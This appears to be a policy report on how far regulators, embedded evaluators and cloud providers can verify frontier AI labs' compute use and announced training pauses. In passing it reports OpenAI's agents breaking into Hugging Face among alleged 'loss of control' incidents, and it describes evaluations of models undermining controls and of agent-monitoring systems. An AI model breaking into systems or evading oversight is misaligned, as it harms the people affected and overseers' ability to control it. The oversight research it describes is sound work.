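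The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler says developers of systemic-risk models also got questions on Article 55, which covers model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. These subjects don't include how companies allocate computing, so the requests probably didn't cover scheduler records.

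The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. This may help a verifier more than the requests do, because an engineer who knew that a company had relabeled a job could report it even if the Commission had not asked about it.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law doesn't require an outside audit. These developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they can comply without showing anyone a compute record.

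The Act also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that announced a training pause for safety reasons but kept training might break this rule. The state's attorney general would have to prove the violation, probably with the company's own records.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over what he called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One was the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Each side in a civil suit can normally demand relevant documents from the other, so the state could obtain logs of the jobs involved. Those logs would not cover everything OpenAI's chips did, and the court could keep them confidential.

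New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties resemble California's, requiring developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, so it too deals mostly with safety documents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. If those audits check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the auditor would need compute records only where the framework includes a commitment about computing, such as delaying a run until certain tests are complete.

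### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, in which Amodei describes such access as the key to verifying any agreement to slow AI development.

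On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators start with fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

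These terms don't make clear whether METR can read job records. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish for commercial reasons, and offers the evaluators' access as a substitute for publication. That suggests METR can see at least some of this information.

METR still can't inspect customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Two of these limits would hamper an audit of chip-hours. Without users' prompts, an auditor can't re-run declared serving work, and without the architecture, the auditor could probably estimate training compute only from chips and hours.

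METR has already seen Anthropic's compute figures in a separate project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster the company's models are improving than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took METR the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They were confident that the faster progress didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

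The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also listed three unreleased models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A yearly electricity total could not have shown these three training runs or when they ended.

The project was far from an audit. The data came from Anthropic, and METR was measuring progress, not looking for undeclared runs. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the details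 are commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up.

McCandlish also describes this project as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so the evaluators may still do the check that Anthropic dropped. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic makes compute allocation one of three measures it shares with the public and promises that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

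Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, because METR is too small, too close to the company and present only as long as Anthropic allows. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team on the October assessment had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The company's power to end access is the most serious of these problems for a verifier looking for a hidden run, though ending it abruptly would itself be a warning.

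### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can, depending on the task, see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to the staff responsible. The list doesn't include scheduler records or any account of how OpenAI divides its computing.

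METR comes closest to inspecting training records. It will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using the run's checkpoints and transcripts of the model's attempts at its tasks. These could help show when the run took place and how the model changed. They can't reveal a run that OpenAI left out, because METR will examine only the run OpenAI selected.

The other three have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months testing whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests of model behavior.

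Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the group's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind a verifier would worry about, but it can't publish the results. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them.

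Staff interviews are also restricted. If employees who aren't on a pre-approved list contact Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

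Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo therefore could not publish a finding based only on an engineer's account of a mislabeled job.

### The White House accord and the cloud companies

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under that description, an auditor would have no specific right to see compute records. CNA reports that experts have also questioned the independence of evaluators picked by the companies.

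NDTV Profit's list of the six companies that signed includes Google and Meta but not Microsoft or Amazon. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, which doesn't require counting chip-hours.

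Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so an evaluator inside Anthropic might learn everything Anthropic ran on Amazon's chips but nothing about what Amazon did with the rest of its fleet.

### Could an outsider have checked OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI announced two training pauses in 2026. The first, according to Axios, was a two-week halt in August to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The second pause, in late September, was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for the most capable models. Tools are programs a model can operate, such as a web browser. Both announcements are OpenAI's own account of what it did.

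A pause in training is harder to confirm than a training run. The records of a run are enough to show that it took place, but to confirm a pause, a company has to account for everything its chips did during that time.

Electricity readings would have helped little, because OpenAI could have reassigned the chips to serving models or running experiments, and each site's load might have stayed flat. Reinforcement learning may also produce too little of the one-second rhythm in power use for a fast meter to detect when it stops.

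Total chip-hours would not settle whether a training run took place, either. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would supply about 586 million chip-hours in two weeks. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 60% utilization needs 4.7 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of that total. The Beam model's reinforcement learning stage, which used about 10,500 GPUs, would have taken about 0.6% of the capacity if each GPU counted as one H100.

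Records of individual jobs would be more useful, and an auditor would want four of them:

1. a list, written when the pause began, of the projects it covered
2. the times at which the scheduler stopped and restarted those jobs
3. the dates of their checkpoints
4. the cloud provider's own records for the same machines

The list matters because OpenAI decided what the pause meant. In August, only training aimed at release had to stop, and an outsider can't tell which jobs those were. The September wording leaves it unclear whether training without tools also had to stop. Checkpoint dates are convincing only if the company couldn't have changed them later, for example because it sent hashes of its logs to an auditor every day during the pause.

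The cloud provider's records are the most independent, since Microsoft, Oracle and others own the machines that OpenAI rents. These records could show whether a large group of chips kept exchanging data after a pause began. If Google or Meta announced a pause in its own data centers, no other company would have such records.

The evaluators' access was also badly timed for this purpose. OpenAI announced its four assessors about seven weeks after the September pause, and none of their assessments is about the pauses. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents, but Bot Mutiny reports that their findings cover those systems as they stood up to 21 July, before either pause.

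If the run that METR is examining is the one OpenAI held back until 28 August, its checkpoint dates could show whether OpenAI really delayed training until then. The Commission could also request the records, but because the AI Act doesn't require pauses, it would have to argue that it needed them to assess something the Act does require, such as reducing systemic risks.

### Access by actor

| Actor | Legal basis | Records within reach | Scheduler records? |
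|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Model documentation, other information needed to check compliance, the model itself | Not named; possible if needed to check compliance |
| European energy authorities | Energy Efficiency Directive | Yearly energy use of each site | No |
| State of California | 2025 frontier AI law; its lawsuit against OpenAI | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports; documents relevant to the suit | Not under the law; possibly through the suit |
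| State of New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Not among its main duties |
| Independent auditors in Illinois | SB 315, from 2028 | None yet | Not before 2028 |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Internal systems open to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Unclear; depends on what the risk teams can see |
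| Four assessors at OpenAI | Voluntary agreements | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Not on the published list |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Safety controls, by OpenAI's description | Not mentioned by OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Cloud providers | Ownership of the machines | Billing, power use and network traffic of customers' jobs | Yes, but not always the customer's own scheduler |
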